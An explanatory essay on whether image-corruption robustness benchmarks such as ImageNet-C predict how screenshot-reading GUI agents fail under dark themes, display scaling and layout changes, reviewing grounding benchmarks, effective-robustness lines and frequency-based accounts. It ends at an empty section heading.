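# Whether image-corruption robustness research predicts how screenshot-reading agents fail

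## What corruption tests measure and how an agent reads a screen

Corruption robustness is how well a computer-vision model keeps its accuracy when blur, noise, fading or another defect degrades its input images. Researchers measure it by degrading ordinary photographs by known amounts and counting how many more the model gets wrong. Screenshot agents, a newer use of machine vision, operate software by looking at images of the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Most of the visual changes they encounter come from settings, such as dark mode, a high-contrast theme or 150% display scaling. Vision researchers have years of results on degraded photographs but far fewer on altered screens, so it matters whether the results for photographs also apply to screens.

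Changing an application's colour theme can make a screenshot-reading agent fail a task it usually completes. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small web applications whose colours, fonts and text they could change through a settings file, and ran agents on the same simple tasks in each version. One agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is an open model that works from screenshots alone. When asked to remove a saved place from a map, it succeeded in 93% of runs with the default theme, which has a white background, and in none with the dark theme.

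The agent may have been unable to make out a button against the dark background. Ullrich and colleagues suggest lower contrast as a possible cause, but their scoring cannot confirm it. They compared the final state of the application with the intended one, which shows that the saved place was still there at the end but not which click missed. On the same task, UI-TARS also fell to 0% when the team kept the default colours and lengthened the descriptions on the pages, and it reached 100% with a black-and-white theme and with an ornate script font. The failure in dark mode could therefore come from faint contrast, unfamiliar colours or something peculiar to this one map page. Corruption research would be most useful if the cause was contrast.

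### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for this research with a dataset called ImageNet-C. It uses programs to apply 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a classifier has to sort into 1,000 categories. Three corruptions add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and four add blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom). Four more imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the last four are digital (altered contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to nearly destructive, which makes 75 versions of the test.

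ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on the test corruptions, because the score is meant to show how a model responds to defects it has not been trained on. Earlier experiments had found that training a network on one type of blur does not teach it to cope with other types, so training on ImageNet-C would make a network look more robust than it is. Agent developers are under no such rule, and may well have trained their agents on thousands of dark-mode screenshots.

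Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ stand for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides the sum by that of a baseline model, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

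The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions:

$$mCE^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c^{f}$$

A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many mistakes on corrupted images as AlexNet.

Each model's error is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others for every model. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does, and without a baseline the hard corruptions would dominate the average. But the division also removes the information about which corruptions are hard. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur, which means it improved on AlexNet more for brightness, but doesn't show that glass blur does more damage. Ranking the corruptions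 themselves requires the undivided error rates.

There is a second complication. A model can earn a good mCE simply by being accurate on everything, even if corruption costs it a great deal. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

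ResNet-50 scores 105.0% by this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer on all images (23.9% on clean ones, against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. DenseNet-121 is an exception to this pattern. It is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% error) but does better on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%.

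### From screenshot to click

Unlike an ImageNet classifier, which produces one label for a whole picture, a screenshot agent has to produce a position on the screen. The image passes through several stages before the agent produces that position.

The software around the model first captures the display, then usually has to shrink the image because vision-language models limit input size. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, explains the limits for Claude models. Claude divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch takes one visual token, the unit in which the model processes an image. Models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568 visual tokens, and neither side of the image may exceed 1,568 pixels. A common 1920×1080 screenshot would need 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens, so it is shrunk to 1456×819, which needs 1,560.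 Models on the high-resolution tier accept up to 4,784 tokens and can take the same screenshot at full size.

Screenshots from larger displays lose more detail when downscaled. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can also operate a desktop, captures the screen of a 16-inch MacBook Pro at 3456×2234 pixels and downscales the image before the model receives it. Even at 1920×1080, downscaling shrinks a 16-pixel-wide icon to about 12 pixels. An agent's ordinary input has therefore lost some detail before any corruption test begins.

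The patches then go to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numerical vectors. Each vector describes the colours and shapes in its patch and, in most current designs, how the patch relates to the rest of the image. The grid is not aligned with the elements of the interface. A patch from the shrunken screenshot covers about 37 by 37 screen pixels, which may hold two small icons, or half of a button and some of the background beside it.

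The language model receives these vectors together with the user's instruction and the record of earlier steps, and it writes an action as text. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the action is a left click at [512, 742]. These coordinates refer to the screenshot the model received, so the application that runs the agent has to convert them to screen coordinates. If the original screen measured 1920×1080 and the screenshot 1456×819, the application multiplies both numbers by about 1.32 and clicks at (675, 978). On high-density displays, where several physical pixels make up one logical pixel, it must also divide by the display's scale factor. A mistake in this conversion shifts every click even if the model has located the button correctly, so an agent that fails after a change of display scale may not have misread the screen.

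After the click, the model gets a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the application reaches its step limit. Claude can also request an enlarged view of one region at full resolution to recover small text made illegible by shrinking the screenshot.

Image corruption enters this chain between the capture and the encoder, but errors can also arise later. In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues studied how UI-TARS 1.5 arrives at its click coordinates by having it click coloured squares in simple grid images. They found that it misclicks systematically even on these clean images.

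### Grounding and the accessibility tree

Such experiments isolate grounding, the ability to find the screen position of the element an instruction describes. Microsoft's *Phi-Ground* gives the example of turning "click the Submit button" into exact screen coordinates. A grounding test usually supplies one screenshot and one instruction, and counts an answer as correct if the predicted point falls inside the box around the target. Current models still miss a fair number of targets in difficult software. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses professional desktop applications, the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 74.1% accuracy for its own 27-billion-parameter model and 76.6% for the highest-scoring model it lists, Qwen-UI-Agent-27B.

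Grounding depends on the instruction as well as the picture. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) gave three related models the same web pages with two kinds of instruction, one that names the target and one that locates it by its neighbour, such as "click the button above X". Accuracy was 27 to 56 percentage points lower with the second kind. No visual change in the study lowered accuracy nearly as much. A low grounding score is therefore weak evidence that a model sees the screen poorly, unless the test holds the instruction fixed while the picture changes.

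Some agents receive the accessibility tree as well as the pixels. This is a structured text description of the interface, which browsers and operating systems maintain mainly so that screen readers can speak it aloud to blind users. It lists elements with their roles and names, such as a button named "Delete". An agent that receives this list can ask for a click on a numbered element, and the browser works out where the element is. A dark theme changes the colours on the screen but normally doesn't change the names and roles in the tree.

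It is therefore important to check what input each agent in a study receives. In Ullrich and colleagues' experiment, UI-TARS had only screenshots, while the other agents also had the tree, and none of them collapsed in the dark theme as UI-TARS did. Web-agent benchmarks often include both kinds of agent. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compares five families of agents that work from screenshots alone with six browser set-ups that supply page text or the page's element structure, most of them with a screenshot as well. If an agent that receives text or element structure still performs well after a change of theme, that input may be the reason.

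The tree is also not always available or sufficient. Many Windows applications provide no usable tree, and many problems on real screens have little to do with appearance. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exposed seven agents to 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. The agents ranged from ones that rely on screenshots to ones that control the browser through its structure. For all seven, the share of tasks completed at least once in three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its undisturbed value.

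### Corruption, re-rendering and layout change

An ImageNet-C-style corruption changes the pixels of a finished image. Pixelation, for example, coarsens the whole picture by the same rule, whether a pixel belongs to a button, a word or empty background. Researchers can corrupt screenshots as easily as photographs. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) tested grounding models on noisy and low-resolution images of mobile, desktop and web interfaces, and found the models highly sensitive to low resolution.

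Re-rendering means that the software draws its interface again under a new setting, such as dark mode. The letters stay as sharp as before. Designers choose the colour of each kind of element separately, so the page background may go from white to near-black while a red warning button and a photograph keep their colours. In general, no single rule for changing pixel values would turn the light screenshot into the dark one. The benchmark by Emelyanov and colleagues has a switch that redraws a page in a dark theme without changing the task or the conditions for success, but they have not yet published separate results for the two themes.

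In a layout change, elements move relative to one another, disappear into menus or take a different form. A typical case is a phone application opening in a tablet's wide format. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on the same 20 Android tasks in the ordinary setting, a dark theme and tablet format. Seven of the nine agents completed fewer tasks in tablet format than in the ordinary setting, while two completed fewer in the dark theme. With only 20 tasks, each one changes an agent's success rate by five percentage points, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to treat layout changes separately from changes like the dark theme.

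A single setting can both re-render the interface and change its layout. At 150% scaling, the system redraws text and icons at a larger size, and if the window then runs out of room, part of a toolbar may fold into a menu. A study that reports one figure for "scaling" may have measured either effect or a mixture.

Researchers who study agents have begun to use the word "corruption" more broadly. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine "common corruptions" to desktop tasks, including pop-ups, changed screen resolution, accidental clicks and loss of the network connection. Like the one behind ImageNet-C, its definition averages performance over a set of corruptions, but it lets a corruption affect the state of the computer and the consequences of an action as well as the image. An agent may therefore do poorly on this benchmark for reasons unrelated to damaged pixels.

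### Three meanings of "predict"

To claim that corruption tests predict how agents fail is to claim at least one of three things, and they need different evidence.

The claim may be about which changes do harm. If so, the corruptions that damage classifiers most should have counterparts among the interface changes that damage agents most. Reduced contrast might correspond to a dark theme with faint text, and pixelation to a screenshot that has lost detail in resizing. Layout change has no obvious counterpart among the 15 corruptions. The closest is elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, but the resemblance is weak. Wang and colleagues tested interface changes by re-rendering the web pages behind 390 single-click steps in several ways. Setting the browser zoom to 70% reduced the accuracy of all three models they tested more than randomly restyling the page did, while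 shrinking only the text caused no statistically significant loss.

The claim may instead be about which models hold up best, which is what mCE was designed to measure. This is a weaker claim, because the ranking of models could carry over from photographs to screens even if no corruption resembled any interface setting. But "best" is ambiguous, as it was for ResNet-50. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GTA1-7B, a model with extra training for clicking, started at 79.3% accuracy and lost about 6 points at 70% zoom, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 66.0% and lost about 4. GTA1 lost more accuracy but is still the better choice for someone who has to work at 70% zoom. Mean corruption error would rank GTA1 higher and relative mCE would rank Qwen higher, so a comparison of rankings has to state which measure it uses.

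The most demanding claim is that corruption research predicts how large the loss will be. Tests on photographs, single clicks and whole tasks measure failure in different units, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. The 70% zoom lowered the scores of Wang and colleagues' models on single clicks by between 3 and 8 percentage points, while the dark theme lowered UI-TARS's score on the map task, which takes several steps, by 93 points. Because these results differ in both the change to the screen and the measure of failure, the gap cannot be attributed to either alone.

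An average can also hide changes in individual results. When Wang and colleagues restyled pages and described the target by its neighbour, GTA1's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, but its result changed on 21.5% of the matched pairs. Almost as many clicks went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A corruption test could therefore correctly predict no average loss and still fail to predict that a working agent would begin to miss some buttons.

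## The case that corruption results carry over to screenshots

Screenshot agents and photograph classifiers both rely on a vision encoder, and every later stage works from its output. If blur makes an "e" and a "c" produce almost the same vectors, the language model can guess the letter from the surrounding words, but it cannot recover a difference the encoder did not pass on. A weakness in the encoder should therefore affect any system that uses it.

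Developers also reuse encoders. LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, takes its encoder from CLIP, an earlier model trained to match pictures with captions. Agent developers often start from a general vision-language model and train it further on screens. A corruption that causes errors in the original encoder therefore has a good chance of causing errors in the models built on it.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) come close to making this argument in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested 11 open vision-language models on degraded images and wrote that robots that use such models for perception inherit their weaknesses. They did not test robots or screenshot agents, so the argument that screenshot agents inherit these weaknesses depends on how well corruption results have carried over between other tasks.

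### From naming objects to finding them

Object detection is closer to clicking than classification is, because a detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities to three collections of photographs. They divided each detector's average score on the corrupted images by its score on the clean ones.

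Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60.4% of its clean score on corrupted images from PASCAL VOC, whose pictures are fairly simple. It kept 50.2% on the more varied COCO and only 33.4% on Cityscapes, which has street scenes with many small objects. PASCAL VOC has a more lenient scoring rule, but COCO and Cityscapes share one, so scoring doesn't explain the gap between those two. If small objects are the reason, corrupted screenshots should be difficult too, since many of their targets are only a few pixels wide.

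The most direct evidence for the encoder argument comes from swapping parts of the detector. A detector has an encoder and a "head", which uses the encoder's output to place and label the boxes. Giving Faster R-CNN a larger encoder raised its COCO score by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. A more elaborate head, Cascade R-CNN, raised the clean score by 4.1 points but the corrupted score by only 1.9. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that a better head cannot extract more information once corruption has impaired the encoding. In a screenshot agent, the language model uses the encoder's output as the head does, so by analogy a more capable language model should help less on a degraded screen than on a clean one.

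They also checked whether their synthetic corruptions were related to ordinary bad conditions. A Faster R-CNN trained on daytime street scenes kept 71.7% of its daytime score at night. One trained in clear weather kept 51.4% of its clear-weather score in the thickest of three realistic simulated fogs. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of various artworks improved results on the corruption tests and raised these two figures to 75.0% and 72.2%. The training that produced better results on the corruption tests therefore also helped at night and in fog. However, the corruption tests would not have predicted the size of the loss, which varied widely even for one detector under the same 15 corruptions.

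How much a corruption changed the pixels was a poor predictor of how much it harmed detection. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but preserve local structure, and detectors performed better under them than under impulse noise, which changes far fewer pixels. By this reasoning, the fact that a dark theme changes nearly every pixel is not enough reason to expect an agent to fail.

### Synthetic blur and real blur

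A model could do well on synthetic blur without handling real camera blur any better. Taori and colleagues argued in 2020 that synthetic tests have this weakness in general. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 blurry photographs they collected from Flickr. They ran ten networks, mostly versions of ResNet-50 trained differently, on the photographs and compared the error rates with those on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs.

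The networks ranked similarly on synthetic and real blur. Every network that beat the plain ResNet-50 on synthetic blur also beat it on real blur, and the one network that did worse on synthetic blur also did worse on real blur. The gains were smaller on real blur, however. The best training recipe, which combined two ways of distorting the training images (DeepAugment and AugMix), cut the error rate from 65% to 45% on synthetic blur but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur. Synthetic blur was thus a good guide to which model to choose, but it overstated the benefit of choosing the best one nearly threefold.

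The same recipe also helped with changes other than corruption. It reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2% on paintings, toys, embroidery and other artistic versions of familiar objects. But on photographs of clothing, a ResNet-50 trained on medium-sized garments scored 77.6 on similar pictures and 39.4 when the garments took up less of the image, and neither DeepAugment nor AugMix improved the lower score. If the same pattern holds for screenshots, robustness to corruption may help an agent more with an unfamiliar visual style than with an interface drawn at a smaller size.

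### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images

Choosing a model may not require a corruption test if the most accurate model on ordinary images is also the most accurate on altered ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training data against its accuracy on images that differed in some way.

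Before plotting, they converted the percentages with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which expresses a percentage as a position on the normal bell curve. The models then fell close to a straight line for many of the changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the line accounted for 99% of the variation between models under fog and 94% under changed brightness. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data of the same kind usually moved it along the line. Researchers call a model's height above such a line its effective robustness.

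Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why a line appears. Suppose the images of two categories form two round clouds of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$. It may also push the clouds in a random direction, but with many dimensions this hardly matters. For any linear classifier that had no information about the shift,

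$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after the shift}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before the shift})$$

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier that was 90% accurate drops to about 81.5%, while one that was 99% accurate drops less, to about 94.8%.

This is strong support for predicting which models will be most accurate after a change. In the zoom tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, GTA1 lost more accuracy than Qwen but stayed ahead. A line can also predict how much accuracy a new model will lose, but only after somebody has tested enough other models on the same change to draw it, so a line for fog can't be used for dark mode.

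A model's accuracy on the original images does not always predict its accuracy on changed ones, so a linear relationship would have to be tested for screenshots before anyone relied on it. Under plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a straight line accounted for only 44% of the variation. The figure rose to 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, which suggests that the form of a change matters as well as its strength. The fit was worse for medical images, where models that were 95% accurate at spotting tumours in tissue samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data and features irrelevant to the task can even reverse the relationship, so that more accurate models do worse after the shift.

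### Finding elements on a document page

Scanned pages look much more like screenshots than street scenes do. They contain blocks of small text on a plain background. Document layout analysis, the task of drawing boxes around the titles, paragraphs, tables and figures on a page, is close to finding the elements of an interface.

In *RoDLA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a corruption test for this task from almost 450,000 page images. It has 12 kinds of damage, including blur, uneven lighting, ink bleeding through the paper and visible paper fibres, each at three severities. They trained every model on clean pages only and scored it out of 100 for how well its boxes matched the correct ones.

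Blur hurt some models far more than others. On PubLayNet, a collection of scientific articles, a detector based on DiT, an encoder trained on scanned documents, scored 94.5 on clean pages and 93.8 on defocused ones. Another detector, Co-DINO with an encoder called Swin, scored 94.3 on clean pages but 35.0 on defocused ones. The clean scores did not predict this difference, so the straight-line pattern from photographs evidently cannot be relied on for document pages.

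These results also weaken the encoder argument. Chen and colleagues paired one encoder design, InternImage, with several detection methods. On defocused pages, it scored 90.9 with DINO and 37.9 with Co-DINO, although the two scores were within about a point of each other on clean pages. Training normally adjusts the encoder along with the rest of the detector, so the trained encoders may have differed even though they started out alike. Still, the choice of encoder alone would have been a poor predictor of how a system handled blur.

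The DiT detector's relative robustness carried over from one collection of documents to another. On PubLayNet, it kept 81% of its clean score, averaged over all the kinds of damage, which was a larger share than any other model kept. It also kept the largest share, 84%, on DocLayNet, which adds brochures and business letters. But its accuracy ranking, which matters more to a user, did not carry over. On DocLayNet, it was the least accurate of the seven models on clean pages and the sixth most accurate on damaged ones.

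The test supports the claim that blur can disrupt finding elements on a text-heavy page as well as naming objects in photographs. However, the two kinds of damage that Chen and colleagues rated most severe, rotation and paper fibres, do not occur on a normal screen. The test also left out uniformly reduced contrast, inverted colours and changes of scale.

### Reading text and recognising objects

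Agents have to read labels as well as find boxes. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, compared reading with object recognition in a single model, LLaVA 1.5. They applied 19 corruptions, at five severities, to the photographs in two question sets. TextVQA-C has 5,000 questions that require reading text in the picture, such as the year on a calendar. GQA-C has 12,578 questions about objects and their relationships. At the highest severity, LLaVA's approximate accuracy was as follows.

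| Corruption | Reading text (TextVQA-C) | Object questions (GQA-C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 45% |
| Zoom blur | 45% | 51% |
| Elastic distortion | 51.6% | 49.3% |
| Altered contrast | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| Motion blur | 51–52% | 53% |
| Impulse noise | 53% | 50% |
| Frost | 53% | 53% |

Zoom blur and pixelation hurt reading most, followed by defocus blur at about 50%. Pixelation hurt object questions most, followed by elastic distortion. Usama and colleagues instead name blur and snow as the worst corruptions for text, and frost and impulse noise as the worst for objects, but their own accuracy figures don't support this. The figures also don't support their remark that reading is more sensitive to contrast, since altered contrast lowered LLaVA's accuracy by about 6 points on reading and 10 on objects.

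The results for glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, are less clear. Usama and colleagues call it the mildest blur for reading in one passage, with 56% accuracy at the highest severity, and among the most damaging in another. Saxena and colleagues found that it lowered newer models' accuracy, but they tested general questions about images rather than reading. Its mildest setting reduced accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.6 for a severe reduction in brightness.

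LLaVA was the only model in the study, so TextVQA-C and GQA-C can support claims about which changes do harm, but not about which models hold up best. Other work suggests that the worst corruptions are partly the same across models. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) also found zoom blur the most damaging image corruption. Saxena and colleagues' main comparison tested nine models on MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures. Each model lost 26 to 34 points in its worst setting, and the most damaging settings were largely the same for all nine: strong and medium versions of a resampling operation, and strong elastic distortion.

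Model rankings were less stable. Saxena and colleagues calculated mean corruption error for the same nine models on MMBench and on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. InternVL3.5-14B came seventh on MMBench and first on MMMU-Pro. The corruptions were identical, so the difference must come from the questions. Switching from answering questions to clicking changes the task more than switching between two sets of questions does.

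Damage to the encoder's output does not always affect the answer, either. *Response Wide Shut* (2025) measured the effect of noise, blur and snow at successive stages inside vision-language models. The final responses appeared to be the most robust stage, because much of the visual information did not reach them even when the images were clean. A model can seem robust to blur because it makes little use of the detail that blur removes. Clicking on a small icon depends more on that detail than answering a general question does, so the same encoder damage might cause an agent to fail more often.

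### Blur and fine detail

A common explanation for these patterns, the frequency account, comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change rapidly and form edges and fine detail. Corruptions differ in which frequencies they alter.

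Blur removes high frequencies. A Gaussian blur with a width of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A one-pixel blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. Letter strokes two pixels wide with two-pixel gaps keep about 29% of their contrast, while bars 20 pixels wide with 20-pixel gaps keep 99%. A button's outline can therefore survive a blur that closes the gap distinguishing a "c" from an "o". Lowering the contrast of the whole image, however, weakens coarse and fine patterns by the same proportion.

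Training that makes a network more robust to one kind of corruption can make it less robust to another. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images altered to fool it. Its corruption error was slightly lower than the plain ResNet-50's for pixelation (72% against 77%), but much higher for fog (118% against 66%) and altered contrast (111% against 71%). An agent developer who relied on the average over all corruptions would miss this trade-off.

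Usama and colleagues use the frequency account to explain their LLaVA results. They argue that LLaVA's encoder favours low frequencies because it averages information across the image. This would explain why JPEG compression, which mostly discards fine detail, did little harm. It fits less well with the damage from pixelation, which they attribute to both lost detail and the artificial edges of the blocks. They did not measure which frequencies LLaVA depends on, so the explanation is an interpretation made after the fact.

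Colour inversion is harder for the frequency account to explain. Inverting an image turns light into dark but keeps the strength of every wave pattern, so if lost frequencies were the only cause of harm, inversion would do none. Saxena and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on MMBench by an average of 10.1 points, more than most of their corruptions did at the highest severity. The frequency account is more useful for blur and resizing than for changes of colour.

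Its predictions also depend on the model. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculated how strongly a model's output responds to small changes at each frequency. The most influential frequencies varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. An encoder trained extensively on screenshots may therefore depend on different details from one trained mostly on photographs, even if they share an architecture.

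## The case that interface changes are a different problem

Blur removes detail from a finished image, while a dark theme produces a new image that is as sharp as the old one. On the opposing view, a model's results on blurred, noisy and faded pictures therefore do little to predict how well it will handle a new theme or display scale. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on photographs and icons that did not involve agents, so applying it to screenshots is an inference.

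### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They called a shift synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images, and natural if the images were unmodified. By that definition, a dark-mode screenshot is a natural shift, because the software drew it that way. The natural shifts they tested came mostly from photographs and video frames. For example, ImageNetV2 is a second set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

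Accurate models tend to do well on every test, which can make corruption scores look more informative than they are. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by fitting a line, $\beta$, to 78 standard models and calculating each model's effective robustness, its height above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f))$$

If the line predicts 60% and the model scores 62%, its effective robustness is 2 points. Taori and colleagues then checked whether models that resisted corruption also had high effective robustness on natural shifts. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

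| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new test photographs) | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. For example, combining DeepAugment and AugMix, which had helped with real camera blur, raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%. But the network's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.77 to −0.08 points, still just below the line.

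The last row of the table, ImageNet-R, supports the opposing view less than the other rows do. ImageNet-R shows familiar things in unfamiliar styles, so it is the closest of these shifts to a new interface theme. Among models made robust by methods other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. Corruption tests may therefore be a better guide to restyled images than to new photographs, at least for some kinds of model.

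Averaging over many corruptions could hide one that predicts well, so Taori and colleagues examined each corruption separately. Reduced contrast, the most relevant to interface themes, had correlations of 0.26 with ImageNetV2 and 0.28 with ObjectNet. On two other tests, which check whether a model stays correct across nearly identical video frames, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.54, so models that handled low contrast better tended to do worse on these tests. Adversarially trained networks probably explain much of this, since they did well on the video tests and badly at low contrast. Brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but a network trained on brightened images was slightly below the line there.

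This is consistent with the straight-line pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, where standard models' accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

### Training on one distortion

If robustness were a single ability, a network that learned to cope with one distortion would cope better with others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, using photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as dogs, chairs and clocks.

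They first compared three networks with people on photographs altered in 12 ways. The networks did about as well as people when the photographs lost their colour or had their colours replaced with opposite ones. They did slightly worse than people at low contrast, and much worse with blur and with uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of each pixel by a random amount.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion but often failed on others. One network learned to recognise objects through salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two kinds look much alike to people.

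Training on many distortions did not make networks robust to a new one. Two networks each learned to handle eight distortions but scored only 11% to 14% on the type of noise left out of their training. Guessing would have scored about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Taori and colleagues found the same pattern with the ImageNet-C corruptions. Training a ResNet-50 on images with reduced contrast even lowered its average accuracy over all corruptions, from 42.1% to 40.9%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by four points.

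These results make it hard to infer that an agent that tolerates blur will also tolerate a dark theme. But robustness can sometimes carry over. DeepAugment and AugMix improved networks' results on the ImageNet-C corruptions without training the networks on those corruptions. The noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments was also heavy, and a network may generalize more easily to mild changes than to severe ones.

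### Lost detail and unfamiliar appearance

The argument from information starts with what a change leaves in the picture. Let $X$ be a screenshot, $Y$ the position of the button the agent has to click, and $g$ some processing of the pixels. Writing $I$ for the amount of information one thing carries about another, a basic result of information theory is that processing cannot add any:

$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

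The two sides are equal if the processing can be undone. Strong blur followed by rounding to whole pixel values generally can't be undone, because different letters may end up as the same smudge. Colour inversion replaces a pixel value $v$ with $255 - v$, so a second inversion restores the original exactly and an ideal reader would lose nothing. The loss that Saxena and colleagues measured under inversion must therefore come from how the models handled an unfamiliar picture.

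A theme change follows no single rule of this kind, so a practical substitute is to check whether a person can still read every word and find every control. If so, the screenshot contains enough information to click in the right place, and an agent that misses has failed to use it. The person should look at the same shrunken screenshot the model receives, since text that is clear on the display may be illegible after resizing. A theme that puts dark grey labels on a black background, for example, would fail this check.

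If blur has erased a label, training can't recover it, and the agent needs a sharper picture. But if a dark theme leaves the labels legible, an agent could in principle do as well as it does on the light theme.

But corruption can make an image unfamiliar as well as remove detail. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, the specialist's score of over 70% shows that the noisy pictures still contained most of what a network needed. The networks that scored 11% to 14% on the same noise therefore failed mainly because it was new to them. Corruption tests are thus more like theme changes than the argument implies. This doesn't make them better predictors, because familiarity with one kind of noise didn't help with the other.

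In web-page tests by Wang and colleagues, restyling a page changed whether the click was right in 14.9% of all comparisons, and zooming out to 70% did so in 15.5%. Zooming out made 485 correct clicks wrong and 241 wrong clicks right, while restyling made 378 correct clicks wrong and 320 wrong clicks right. If restyling had mainly destroyed detail, it should have made far more clicks wrong than right. The near balance suggests that the models were reacting to appearance, but the restyled pages differed in button order as well as in colours and shapes.

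### Icons in an unfamiliar style

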